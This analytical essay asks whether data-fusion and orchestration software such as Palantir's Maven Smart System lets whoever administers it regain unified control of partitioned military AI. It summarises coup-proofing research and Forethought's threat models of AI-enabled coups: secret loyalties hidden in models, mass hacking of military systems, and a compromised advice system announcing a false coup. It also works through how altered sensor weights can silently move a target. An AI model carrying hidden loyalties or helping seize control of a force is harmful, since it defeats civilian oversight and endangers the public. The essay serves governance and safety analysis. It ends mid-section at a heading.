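# Data Fusion and Orchestration Layers: Do They Undo the Division of Military AI Functions?

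## Why states divide security functions, and what joining them means

Partitioning military AI is a proposed safeguard against a small group seizing a state. It divides a security force's functions, such as surveillance, targeting, strike and logistics, among separate AI systems, suppliers or commanders, so that none of them can use force alone. Rulers who feared their own armies have often kept several armed bodies under separate command, and the proposal borrows from this old practice. Political scientists have tried to measure how well the practice worked. The US armed forces are now connecting their functions through common software, which may undo the division.

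### Why a coup needs many people

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227, about half, succeeded.

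Coup plotters are usually too few to run a country or defeat its whole army, so they depend on everyone else going along. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains how this works in Daniel Filan's *46*, a 2025 podcast interview, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight other soldiers from their own country, and each wants to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. Soldiers who detest the government ordinarily still obey it, because colleagues who may detest it just as much would arrest them for disobeying.

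The plotters have to change that guess for everyone at once. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, and occupy a few important buildings. Or they call the top officers into a room, declare that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait. If nobody objects, the claim more or less becomes true. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can take a state this way even if two-thirds of it would prefer the old government, as long as those two-thirds do not know that the others share their preference.

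A coup therefore needs a few people to act and far more to stand aside. A ruler can try to prevent one by influencing either group.

### Counterbalancing in practice

Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein took power in Iraq in 1979. Both kept it despite military defeat. Quinlivan (1999) wrote *Coup-Proofing* while both men and the Saudi royal family still ruled, and asked how the three regimes had stayed in power.

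He found much the same measures in each country. The rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen and members of their own sect. They built a second army beside the regular one. They set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the officers and each other and had their own channels to the leadership. They encouraged professional skill in the regular forces, and they funded all these measures.

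The second army is the core of what scholars call counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed bodies under separate command so that each can block another's coup. According to Quinlivan, such a force must be loyal and strong enough to engage disloyal troops close to the places where the regime is vulnerable, but it need not match the regular army in size or be able to beat it in a civil war. Its weapons should resemble those of regular units, so that officers have to take it seriously, and it should report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry.

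Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army in new military cities near the borders and likely invasion routes. It placed key garrisons of the National Guard, which recruits from tribes that stayed loyal to the kingdom's founder during a 1929 revolt, between those troops and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard was still one oversized brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980, and Saddam Hussein kept it out of the initial invasion. When he later committed it to the fight for Khorramshahr, a unit returned to Baghdad to protect the regime.

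The Saudis commonly restricted the fuel for air force training flights. This smaller measure comes closer to a partition of functions, because the pilots kept their aircraft and weapons while someone else decided how far they could fly.

All of these bodies, including the second army and the security agencies, still answered to the ruler, so control was divided only at the levels below him.

### How well it has worked

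The survival of three regimes with second armies is weak evidence that those armies saved them. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, makes the same criticism of many earlier studies, which looked at rulers who had counterbalanced and survived and could not tell whether counterbalancing caused their survival. She therefore collected data on failures as well. For her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, and where the force was stationed. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes the State Security Forces dataset, in which she published the data for 1960 to 2010.

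De Bruin's main result is that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed. To find out why, she combined the statistics with sixteen case studies in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018). Officers of separate forces seldom meet, so they may find it hard to coordinate a plot. Alternatively, members of the second force may resist a coup because they expect a new regime to demote or disband them. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, twelve of the attempts failed and four succeeded. The threat of resistance featured far more prominently in the cases than trouble with coordination. The second force therefore protects the ruler mainly because some of its members fear losing their positions under a new regime.

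Counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts, however. De Bruin found no association with fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a new security force was created. She attributes this rise to resentment in the regular army. This causal claim is weaker than the finding on coup success, because a ruler who already senses a plot is more likely both to create a new force and to face a coup. De Bruin concedes that her data cannot rule this out.

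The risk of a coup attempt also appears to depend on the type of force. De Bruin found that new popular militias and new intelligence services were associated with a higher risk, but found no statistically significant relationship for presidential guards or militarised police. Once a coup begins, an armed counterweight raises the chance that it turns into a civil war. She compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

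Other researchers are, if anything, more skeptical. The economist Jerg Gutmann, in a short review, called the book the most comprehensive account to date but said his own research had made him doubt that counterbalancing prevents coups. He wanted to see whether the result on coup success holds under measures of counterbalancing other than De Bruin's. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer, but that the general risk of a coup stays high. Dividing armed force probably makes coups somewhat less likely to succeed without reducing the desire to attempt them, and it may increase that desire. It also makes the military less effective in combat.

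### What changes when machines do the work

Every mechanism so far depends on people, and the supply of loyal people is limited, so rulers who wanted a large army had to arm people they did not trust. Quinlivan calculates that filling a division with 10,000 ordinary soldiers aged 20 to 39 from a single community, with an age structure like Iraq's, would take every man of that age in a community of more than 70,000. The Alawites, Asad's own sect, made up about 12 percent of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered fewer than 14 per thousand inhabitants, and Quinlivan notes that an internal conflict may call for as many as 20.

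Autonomous weapons remove that limit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, observes that even dictators today rely on others, and that soldiers' reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been an important check on power. If drones and robots fully replace soldiers, whom the machines obey will depend on how they are designed. A head of state or a general might have them built to obey one person. A developer might hide a loyalty in them that no test reveals, or an intruder might take them over.

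Davidson points out to Filan that it would be enough for a tenth of the machines to be disloyal if the other nine-tenths default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's logic again, except that nobody has to bluff. The inactive machines would stand aside because of how their makers built them, regardless of what they knew about the others.

De Bruin's explanation makes it hard to apply counterbalancing to AI. The human guards in her cases resisted because a new regime threatened their posts. A drone has no post to lose, so adding a second fleet of drones does not by itself give anyone or anything a reason to resist. Designers would have to train the systems to refuse unlawful orders, or a custodian, meaning the person, office or supplier whose cooperation a function needs, would have to notice what was happening and withhold that cooperation in time.

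### Three kinds of partition

There is more than one way to divide an automated force. Suppose a state has a large fleet of armed drones.

Dividing military AI by function means that one system handles surveillance, another selects targets, a third flies the drones and fires their weapons, and a fourth manages fuel and munitions. Someone who captures the strike system then controls the drones but has no targets for them and soon runs out of fuel.

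Under a partition by supplier, several companies build the drones and the AI that pilots them. This is meant to limit the damage from a hidden loyalty, since one company could corrupt its own products but not the rest of the fleet. If the companies all relied on the same underlying AI model, however, its maker could corrupt the whole fleet.

A partition by commander splits the fleet into groups, each under a different officer, so a general who wants to use many drones has to go through many people. Forethought's proposed rules include versions of the last two kinds, but no division by function for weapons in the field.

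A state can have one kind of division without the others. If it has a separate system for each of the four functions, but one company supplies them all and one general commands them all, the systems are divided only by function, and that division would hardly constrain the company or the general.

The historical evidence does not apply equally to the three kinds of partition. Counterbalancing is close to a partition by commander, because the National Guard and the Republican Guard were complete forces with their own troops and weapons, and could shoot back. A partition by function produces incomplete forces. They can withhold what the others need, as with the Saudi aircraft and their fuel, but a surveillance system without weapons cannot stop a column of tanks. De Bruin's finding that divided forces defeat coups therefore supports dividing functions only indirectly, since it concerns forces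 that could fight. A unit that can only withhold its contribution offers no protection if the plotters can get the same contribution elsewhere.

### Joining the functions again

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the US military's effort to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services and its allies. It began around 2019 as JADC2, and the Pentagon added "Combined" later, when it expanded the goal to include allies. Palantir builds its main platform, the Maven Smart System.

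Two kinds of software link the separate functions. Data fusion combines reports from many sensors and databases into one estimate of what is where. Orchestration decides which system does what next and passes data and tasks between systems. Together they form a layer between the functions. Its purpose is speed and coordination in war, and no one needs a political motive to build it. But a layer that connects surveillance to targeting and targeting to strike could be a recombination point, a place in a system from which someone can again direct divided functions as one. Much depends on who holds administrative control, the power to set the layer's access rights, data weights, routing, models and software updates. This power is separate from everyday use of the software, and its holder may be a technician, an officer, a minister or an employee of the supplier.

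The kind of power grab also matters. In a coup, part of the state seizes power by force or threat. In an executive takeover, a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power, often over years, by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, and he considers mature democracies much less secure against such takeovers than against military coups.

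Research on counterbalancing is nearly all about coups. Powell and Thyne removed 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders from their list of candidate events because these fell outside their definition of a coup. De Bruin also limits her book to traditional military coups. She later wrote that Donald Trump's efforts to remain in office had shown her some of the limits of studying coups separately from power grabs by sitting leaders.

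A safeguard against one of these dangers may worsen the other. The rulers Quinlivan describes protected themselves from their generals by building forces that answered to them personally, and a leader planning a takeover would want such forces too. Conversely, an officer or supplier who can refuse a president's unlawful order can perhaps also refuse a lawful one, and so gains some of the means for a coup.

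The question is whether whoever controls the layer regains the unified control that dividing the functions takes away. In a coup from below, could an officer, official or supplier with administrative control direct the divided functions against the government? In an executive takeover from above, would a leader who commands the people with administrative control still need anyone else's consent?

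## How fusion and orchestration software links a sensor to a strike

The Maven Smart System (MSS) grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame, as Pigman recounts in *AI at war* (2026). The project's first AI models picked out people and vehicles in the video, which sped up the analysts' work but little else. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir event in March 2026 that during an army exercise the AI's detections had arrived in an operations centre that still ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, according to an unofficial transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*. Most of the delay came from the steps between seeing a target and striking it.

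Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists six of these steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the units. Stanley said the work used to take eight or nine computer systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

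That arrangement spread targeting across many people and systems, though nobody designed it as a safeguard against a coup. MSS brings the sequence together on one screen. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described it to Pigman as "essentially an overlay", which combines feeds from existing sensors and databases.

### One detection, step by step

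Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher. Outsiders know what the Maven Smart System (MSS) does with such a video mainly from public demonstrations, Palantir's documents and training material. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest account. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026) partly overlaps with it, and Baker acknowledges real limits to what a civilian can know.

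MSS first has to combine the video with the other data the military has collected, including satellite images, several kinds of radar data, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly units. Many of these sources use their own data formats, and before MSS, analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, author of a 2026 book on Project Maven. CSIS, which cites her figure, adds that industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates from memory that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it.

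Next, computer-vision models scan the video and draw a yellow box around the truck on the analyst's screen. This detection is a guess and can be wrong. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections were wrong when special operations troops first used the project's models in Somalia. The models have improved since then.

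The software can then check the truck against other reports, such as a nearby radar track, an intercepted radio signal or an entry in a Defense Intelligence Agency database. If they all describe the same truck, the software should merge them into one object with one position, which is data fusion in the strict sense.

A person then checks the result. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, and Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. How useful the check is depends on the person and the pace. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." But *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS, found that operators switched algorithms off when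 they saw accuracy fall.

An attentive operator can still miss an error in the underlying data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them girls. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. A fence was put up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. CSIS holds that MSS can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but Defense One concludes from Minab that targets moved through the system faster than people could validate them. The outdated entry was a human failure that predated MSS, but the strike shows that a person can approve a target at the end of the chain without any independent knowledge of it.

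Once the analyst accepts the truck, three clicks add it as a card to a target board, which looks like the boards office workers use to manage projects. Screenshots from Stanley's demonstration show columns for planned targets, fast-moving targets, targets awaiting a weapon, strikes under way and damage still to assess, and the card moves across the board from left to right.

MSS then ranks the aircraft, vehicles and other weapons that could attack the truck. The user can adjust how much the ranking depends on time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and the fit between weapon and target. In the demonstration, the top match was an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, just over four minutes away.

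An officer chooses from the list. According to Baker, MSS then either sends the package to another officer for approval or moves it straight to execution, depending on who is using it. Very few people may handle the order after that. A Palantir representative told the defence publication Janes about a message that went over Link 16, a military data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. This example concerns Palantir's underlying platform and does not establish that US commands use MSS this way. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* also quotes Polly Scully, the company's UK defence lead, as saying that each military can choose, within the law, how far to automate targeting.

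After the strike, drones or satellites look at the site again. Someone records the damage, and the card moves to the last column.

### The levels of data fusion

Engineers had a standard description of this kind of work long before Project Maven. In the late 1980s, a group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US committee that oversaw defence research, drew up a model to settle what data fusion meant. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), several of whom shaped the model, now define data fusion as combining data to estimate the states of entities. A state can be an entity's position, identity, relationship to another entity or almost anything else one might want to know about it.

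The model sorts the work into levels. The definitions of the first four levels given below follow *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, a 2004 conference paper by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues.

| Level | What it covers | In the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | These pixels form the outline of a vehicle |
| 1 | Single objects | A truck with a launcher is at this position, heading north |
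| 2 | Relationships between objects | It is travelling with a radar vehicle and belongs to a missile battery |
| 3 | Impacts on one's own goals | The battery could soon threaten a friendly ship |
| 4 | Refinement of the process itself | The position is uncertain, so a second drone should take a look |

The levels do not have to run in numerical order. Level 3 can work directly from the output of Level 1, for instance, and any level can run alone if it has the right inputs.

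Level 4, which the original model calls process refinement, differs from the other levels because it leads to an action. The JDL's first definition of data fusion already included evaluating "the need for additional sources, or modification of the process itself". A table by Llinas and colleagues lists ways of associating and estimating for Levels 0 to 3, and planning, control and action for Level 4. A fusion system with a Level 4 therefore directs sensors as well as receiving their reports. In an armed force, the power to send a surveillance drone somewhere is a form of command, and whoever writes the rules for process refinement has some of that power.

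The model's developers found Level 4 an awkward fit, so in the late 1990s they separated estimating from controlling. They kept a Level 4 for assessing how well the system was performing, and treated the direction of sensors and other resources as a parallel activity, resource management, which later got its own levels. In the model, fusion and command are therefore distinct, and a designer could give them to different programs and different administrators.

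In practice, engineers have good reasons to recombine these functions. Christopher Bowman, one of the model's main developers, proposed an architecture that pairs every fusion component with a management component, and each pair gathers and processes data to meet its own changing objectives. Steinberg and colleagues also want data to flow freely within and between the levels, and they warn against models that restrict this flow. Because they want to use all the available information, they see barriers between functions as a defect, but anyone who wants to partition a security force needs those barriers. MSS goes beyond directing sensors, since its ranking tool does for weapons roughly what process refinement does for a second drone.

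### How a setting can move a target

Fusion also gives an administrator influence over what everyone else believes. A textbook calculation shows how.

Two sensors measure how far along a road an object is. The first puts it at 1,000 m and the second at 1,020 m. Neither is exact. The variance of a sensor's error, the average of the squared error, is 100 for the first and 25 for the second, so their typical errors are about 10 m and 5 m. If the errors are independent and neither sensor leans to one side, the best way to combine the readings is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

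estimate = (1,000 × 1/100 + 1,020 × 1/25) ÷ (1/100 + 1/25) = 50.8 ÷ 0.05 = 1,016 m

The variance of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which is lower than either sensor's alone. The second sensor gets 80 percent of the weight because it is more accurate.

Now suppose that an administrator changes the second sensor's variance in the software from 25 to 2,500. Its weight falls from 1/25 to 1/2,500:

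estimate = (1,000 × 1/100 + 1,020 × 1/2,500) ÷ (1/100 + 1/2,500) = 10.408 ÷ 0.0104 ≈ 1,001 m

The object's position on the map has shifted by 15 m, possibly from one building to the next, although nobody has touched a sensor. The second sensor still reports 1,020 m, and its crew would find no fault if they checked it. The crew now has almost no influence on the result, even though it still fully controls its own function.

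The change raises the variance of the combined estimate from 20 to about 96, so a user who can see the error margin would notice that the position had become less certain. The administrator could avoid this by leaving the second sensor's variance unchanged and lowering the first's from 100 to 1. The variances affect the estimated position only through their ratio, so the estimate again comes out at about 1,001 m. Its variance is now just below 1, so the wrong position looks more certain than the correct one, whose variance was 20.

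This version can fail a check that fusion systems make before combining two reports. The system has to decide whether the reports concern the same object, and a common test compares the gap between them with the expected error. With the original settings, a gap of 20 m is 1.8 times the expected error and passes easily. After the cut, it is 3.9 times the expected error, and many systems would conclude that there were two objects. Tampering with weights can therefore be detected, but only by someone who has access to the settings, the error margins or the raw reports, and a reason to look.

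An armed force also cannot simply freeze the settings, because sensors and algorithms get better and worse. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Somebody has to be able to make such adjustments, and it can be hard to tell an honest correction from a dishonest one.

### What orchestration adds

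Fusion produces a picture, and orchestration lets people act on it from the same place. Orchestration depends on a shared data model, which Palantir and Stanley call an ontology. The model is a set of common definitions for things like targets, units and munitions, and for the links between them. It lets the software connect a detection in an imagery program to a fuel level in an air force database, and work out that a particular aircraft has enough fuel to reach a particular truck. Stanley said it took seven years to build MSS to this point, including connecting the data and the separate systems.

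Palantir later added language models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which its *AIP capabilities* describes as a way to connect AI to operations. CSIS, drawing on unpublished company documents, describes three AIP tools in MSS. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have their own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people build and release language-model functions without writing code.

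An assistant like this is often called an agent because its language model can use other programs as well as produce text. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several courses of action and advanced parts of a plan, all in the same window. The scenario was invented, and the demonstration showed features that Palantir was still planning. In March 2026 the company described working examples. In one, MSS received detections from an outside AI system, and agents could answer questions about them. In another, an agent took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

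Accounts differ on how much the language models matter. Defense One considers Claude, the Anthropic model that MSS has used, an add-on. The parts that fuse data and assess damage are older than any language model, and Claude coordinates other modules without recommending targets directly. Baker agrees, and complains that the public argument about Claude has drawn attention away from Maven itself. But an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both accounts could be right, since a language model could speed up a system that would also run without it, though the fivefold figure comes from that official alone.

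The agents matter to the division of functions mainly because they let fewer, less skilled people use many tools at once. An officer who once had to take questions to an imagery analyst, a munitions specialist and a planner can now put more of them to one assistant.

The models come from a catalogue, which on Palantir's commercial platform includes models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Palantir's *Model Catalog* describes how administrators can limit which models are displayed, for example by hiding experimental ones. The choice of models on classified networks has been much narrower. Claude was the first leading model to run there, and it powered the language features of MSS until the Pentagon moved to drop it in 2026.

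### What an administrator can change

Palantir has not published the administrator's manual for MSS, but MSS runs on Palantir's platform, and Palantir's *Enable AIP features* documents some of the controls that commercial customers get. Together with the accounts of MSS, it suggests six powers:

- Access. The administrator sets who can see which data and take which actions. Probasco reports that MSS limits data and changes the screen according to a user's role or clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. The same feature could hide a target from an officer who might object to it.
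- Weights. These determine how much each source counts in the fused estimate, and how the software trades off speed, distance and fuel when it ranks weapons. Users can adjust the ranking themselves, at least in the demonstration.
- Routing. Every target package needs a path, and somebody has to configure which officer receives it and whether it must wait for approval.
- Model choice. On the commercial platform, administrators switch families of language models on or off, for everyone or for one organisation within the customer. The documentation warns that switching a family off breaks every workflow that relies on it. If Palantir has marked a family as disallowed for legal, geographical or technical reasons, only the company's support staff can make it available.
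- Updates. Whoever writes and installs new code can change any of the other settings, and much else. The 18th Airborne Corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers. The Kentucky National Guard describes a five-person artillery team in Qatar that worked next to a Maven representative and recommended changes to the software.
- Hosting. MSS has to run on somebody's servers. The people who operate them can keep the system running, cut it off or restore an earlier version.

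One person does not have to hold all six. While the army was developing MSS, the defence contractor ECS Federal brought companies in and removed them. At least 21 firms took part, and the army hired another firm, the MORSE Corporation, for continuous testing. The line between using and administering MSS may also be blurring. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for a course that would teach soldiers to build their own tools in MSS with little or no code.

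The powers also differ in how soon anyone would notice their misuse. If an administrator turns off a model, workflows stop and people complain. A changed weight or a rerouted approval can go unnoticed because every screen still works normally. An update can have either effect, and can also alter the records that an investigator would need.

### How much difference the software makes

Almost all the public performance figures come from people who built, bought or championed MSS.

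Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The study leaves out operational details because MSS was in active use, so readers cannot check how the corps made the comparison. The Iraq cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was running exercises that ended, at most, with live fire at practice targets.

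Writers often cite this number alongside the army's goal of a thousand targeting decisions an hour. Probasco does not report that anyone has reached that goal. Baker calculates that it would require one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each of the 20 people, which would leave little time for doubts about any single target.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in late 2020 soldiers and marines used a commercial satellite image and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank at an army base, then sent its details to a missile launcher. Passing on the target took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander. His figure measures the transfer of data, not how long a commander needs to decide whether the target is lawful or worth hitting.

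Evidence from real wars is harder to interpret. According to Kraus, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible targets and passed as many as 267 in a single day to Ukrainian forces. That figure does not show how many were correct.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. CSIS credits MSS with helping and calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Pigman writes more cautiously that one can assume Maven played a central role, and notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. Three weeks into the war, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The opening day of a planned campaign is a poor test of how fast software finds targets, because staff can prepare a target list in advance. The count also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are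 in range. Neither account separates the software's contribution from these factors.

The evidence shows that fewer people can now handle more targets, but not by what factor. For a partition, the reduction in staff matters more than the gain in speed. Each of the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell might have noticed an unlawful target, delayed the strike or told a colleague. Much of their work was probably routine, and few of them could have stopped a strike alone. But a coup depends on many people not resisting, and a cell of 20 is easier to fill with loyalists than one of 2,000.

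### From targeting to logistics and budgets

MSS began as a way to connect intelligence and operations. Of the four functions, it has mainly covered surveillance, targeting and strike, and has covered logistics least. In 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps was already exploring whether the same approach could give commanders a global view of their supply chains and let them test how shortages would affect an operation.

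By September 2026 this had become policy for the whole department. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports a speech in which Stanley said MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. The war with Iran had shown that planners needed to compare their operations with a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. The Pentagon was therefore working to add force readiness and location, supply chains, budgets and simulations to MSS. Stanley called this "horizontal integration" of separate directorates' data.

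The military case for extending MSS to logistics is obvious, since planners need to know whether a plan would use up the missiles in a month. But the extension also weakens one of the divisions that a partition by function relies on. A person who captured only the strike system would not know how much fuel and ammunition remained, where they were or which units could move, but someone with full access to the extended MSS would.

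The additions Stanley described concern data for planning and decisions, and Defense One does not report that MSS can release fuel or ammunition by itself. The Saudi officials who restricted fuel for training flights controlled a physical supply, and a depot commander today can still withhold supplies. But to refuse an improper request, the commander has to recognise that it is improper. If requests and information about their purpose both arrive through MSS, the commander's judgement depends on whoever administers the system.

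## The view that control of the layer is control of the force

If one piece of software can direct surveillance, targeting, strike and logistics, whoever controls it may no longer need the people responsible for each function. On this view, a state can divide its automated force among many systems, suppliers and commanders and still leave all of it within one person's reach. The argument has four premises:

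1. A partition protects a state only if the use of force requires the consent of several custodians who decide independently.
2. The layer can send tasks to every function.
3. Each function carries out any task that reaches it through the layer in the right form and with the right authorisation.
4. Whoever has administrative control of the layer decides what counts as the right authorisation.

If these premises are true, whoever has administrative control of the layer can use the whole force without anyone else's consent, and the partition no longer protects the state from that person. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Different writers defend different premises, mostly with other technologies in mind.

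### Why the number of consents matters

Davidson uses the idea of separate consents to explain why arms manufacturers do not overthrow the states they supply. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, his 2025 interview with Filan, he says he knows of no such coup. Manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons, and the soldiers are committed to the rule of law. A state also buys from several companies, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one developer's AI designed all the weapons, no collusion would be needed.

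Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against this in Forethought's report. Their rule on command is that no single person should be able to control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They suggest either dividing autonomous weapons by commander, so that junior officers each control a small group, or letting a large group act together only on orders that several people have approved. Larger changes of objective could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

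A plotter may not need many weapons. Forethought cites two examples from De Bruin's book. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Someone who controlled the layer might likewise need to direct only a small part of the force, as long as the rest stayed idle.

The rules also call for several suppliers of autonomous weapons. Forethought wants the AI that designs and pilots the weapons to come from several projects too, because sharing one AI model would undo the division among suppliers. The weapons should have a human-controlled remote off-switch that works even if the neural network does not behave as intended.

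This reasoning about suppliers has the same form as the argument about the layer, which is that dividing the visible parts of a force achieves little if they all depend on one shared component. Davidson and his co-authors look for that component in the AI models, where someone could hide a loyalty. The layer is another candidate, and nobody has to hide anything in it, because its administrator can change the settings openly with valid credentials.

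Forethought recommends something like a partition by function inside AI companies. One team would write the document that describes how a model should behave, another would turn it into training data, and a third would train the model. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty than someone who could influence every stage. The same logic applies to a force in the field, where an administrator of the layer may be able to influence every stage from detection to strike.

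### What the rules do not cover

None of the rules mentions fusion, orchestration or any other software that joins military systems. The principle that no one should control enough military AI for a coup is broad enough to cover the layer's administrator if "control" includes the power to set access rights and routing, but the specific measures are less helpful.

Dividing weapons among junior officers works only if orders have to pass through those officers. If the layer can send tasks directly to the weapons, an administrator can route orders around them. Joint approval has a different weakness, because the program that records the approvals, counts them and releases the order would probably be part of the layer. An administrator who changed the required number of approvals from five to one would not need the other four people to agree.

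This is a gap in the measures, not a flaw in the principle. Forethought admits significant uncertainty about which rules would work best. The report also came out in April 2025, well before the Pentagon announced it would extend MSS to supply chains and budgets.

Two of the report's invented scenarios come closer to the problem. In one, a government centralises AI development, and a small group that includes the president keeps exclusive access to the most advanced hacking capabilities, while robots replace more and more soldiers. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into many military systems at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. Forethought considers such an attack possible because one project's AI may design most military systems in a hurry and reuse software, so a few vulnerabilities would give access to most of them.

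The president in this scenario needs better hacking tools than anyone else has, but an administrator of the layer already has valid credentials for the systems it connects and could do similar damage with ordinary skills. Both cases require weapons that act without soldiers, so neither applies to a present-day army.

In the other scenario, the military still has human soldiers but relies on AI for strategic advice. It has several suppliers, but most personnel use the one system that is better than the rest. As tensions with a foreign adversary grow, some senior officials become convinced that the civilian government will fatally compromise national security. They hack into the advice system and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. They occupy key buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the military seriously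 resists.

No one gives an order through the advice system. The officers keep their units and could refuse, but each concludes that the others have already switched sides. The hacked system plays the same role as the captured radio station in Singh's account, except that its audience already trusts it for professional advice. The scenario therefore does not support the premise that functions carry out whatever the layer sends them. It gives a separate reason to worry about shared software, because custodians who all consult the same source may all make the same decision. The military had several suppliers, but this did not help because most users had chosen the same product.

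These scenarios illustrate a mechanism but are not evidence that it is likely. Davidson told AXRP he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, and called the number "very made up".

### Central control of scattered decisions

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has argued that software can replace decisions that many officials now make for themselves. When he worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, he found the federal bureaucracy very hard to govern. Information was held in separate offices, and civil servants had great autonomy, mainly because no president could supervise millions of employees. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) predicts that AI will change this. AI could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch, which would make complete central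 control technically feasible for the first time.

Rozenshtein's argument concerns presidents, so it applies to executive takeovers and not to coups from below. A president might be able to control the layer by appointing or instructing the people who administer it, without having to seize it. Rozenshtein also argues that such a concentration of power fits comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. If he is right, the administrators might have no clear legal ground for refusing a president's instructions.

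The technical part of his case is weaker. He divides the work of AI into collecting data, analysing it and acting on it. For collection, he cites Project Maven and the comparison from exercises between 20 people and 2,000. For analysis, he cites software, such as Palantir's, that combines the databases of dozens of agencies. His examples of action include an AI-piloted F-16 in mock dogfights. These capabilities are real, but they belong to separate programmes, so they do not show that one person could direct all three kinds of work through common software.

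The premise that the layer can reach every function is therefore partly a forecast. MSS already connects surveillance, targeting and strike, and *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that such software can help with much more than targeting. But the planned extension of MSS to logistics concerns data, and the argument that control of the layer is control of the force applies fully only where the layer can also trigger the action.

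### What combined permissions allow

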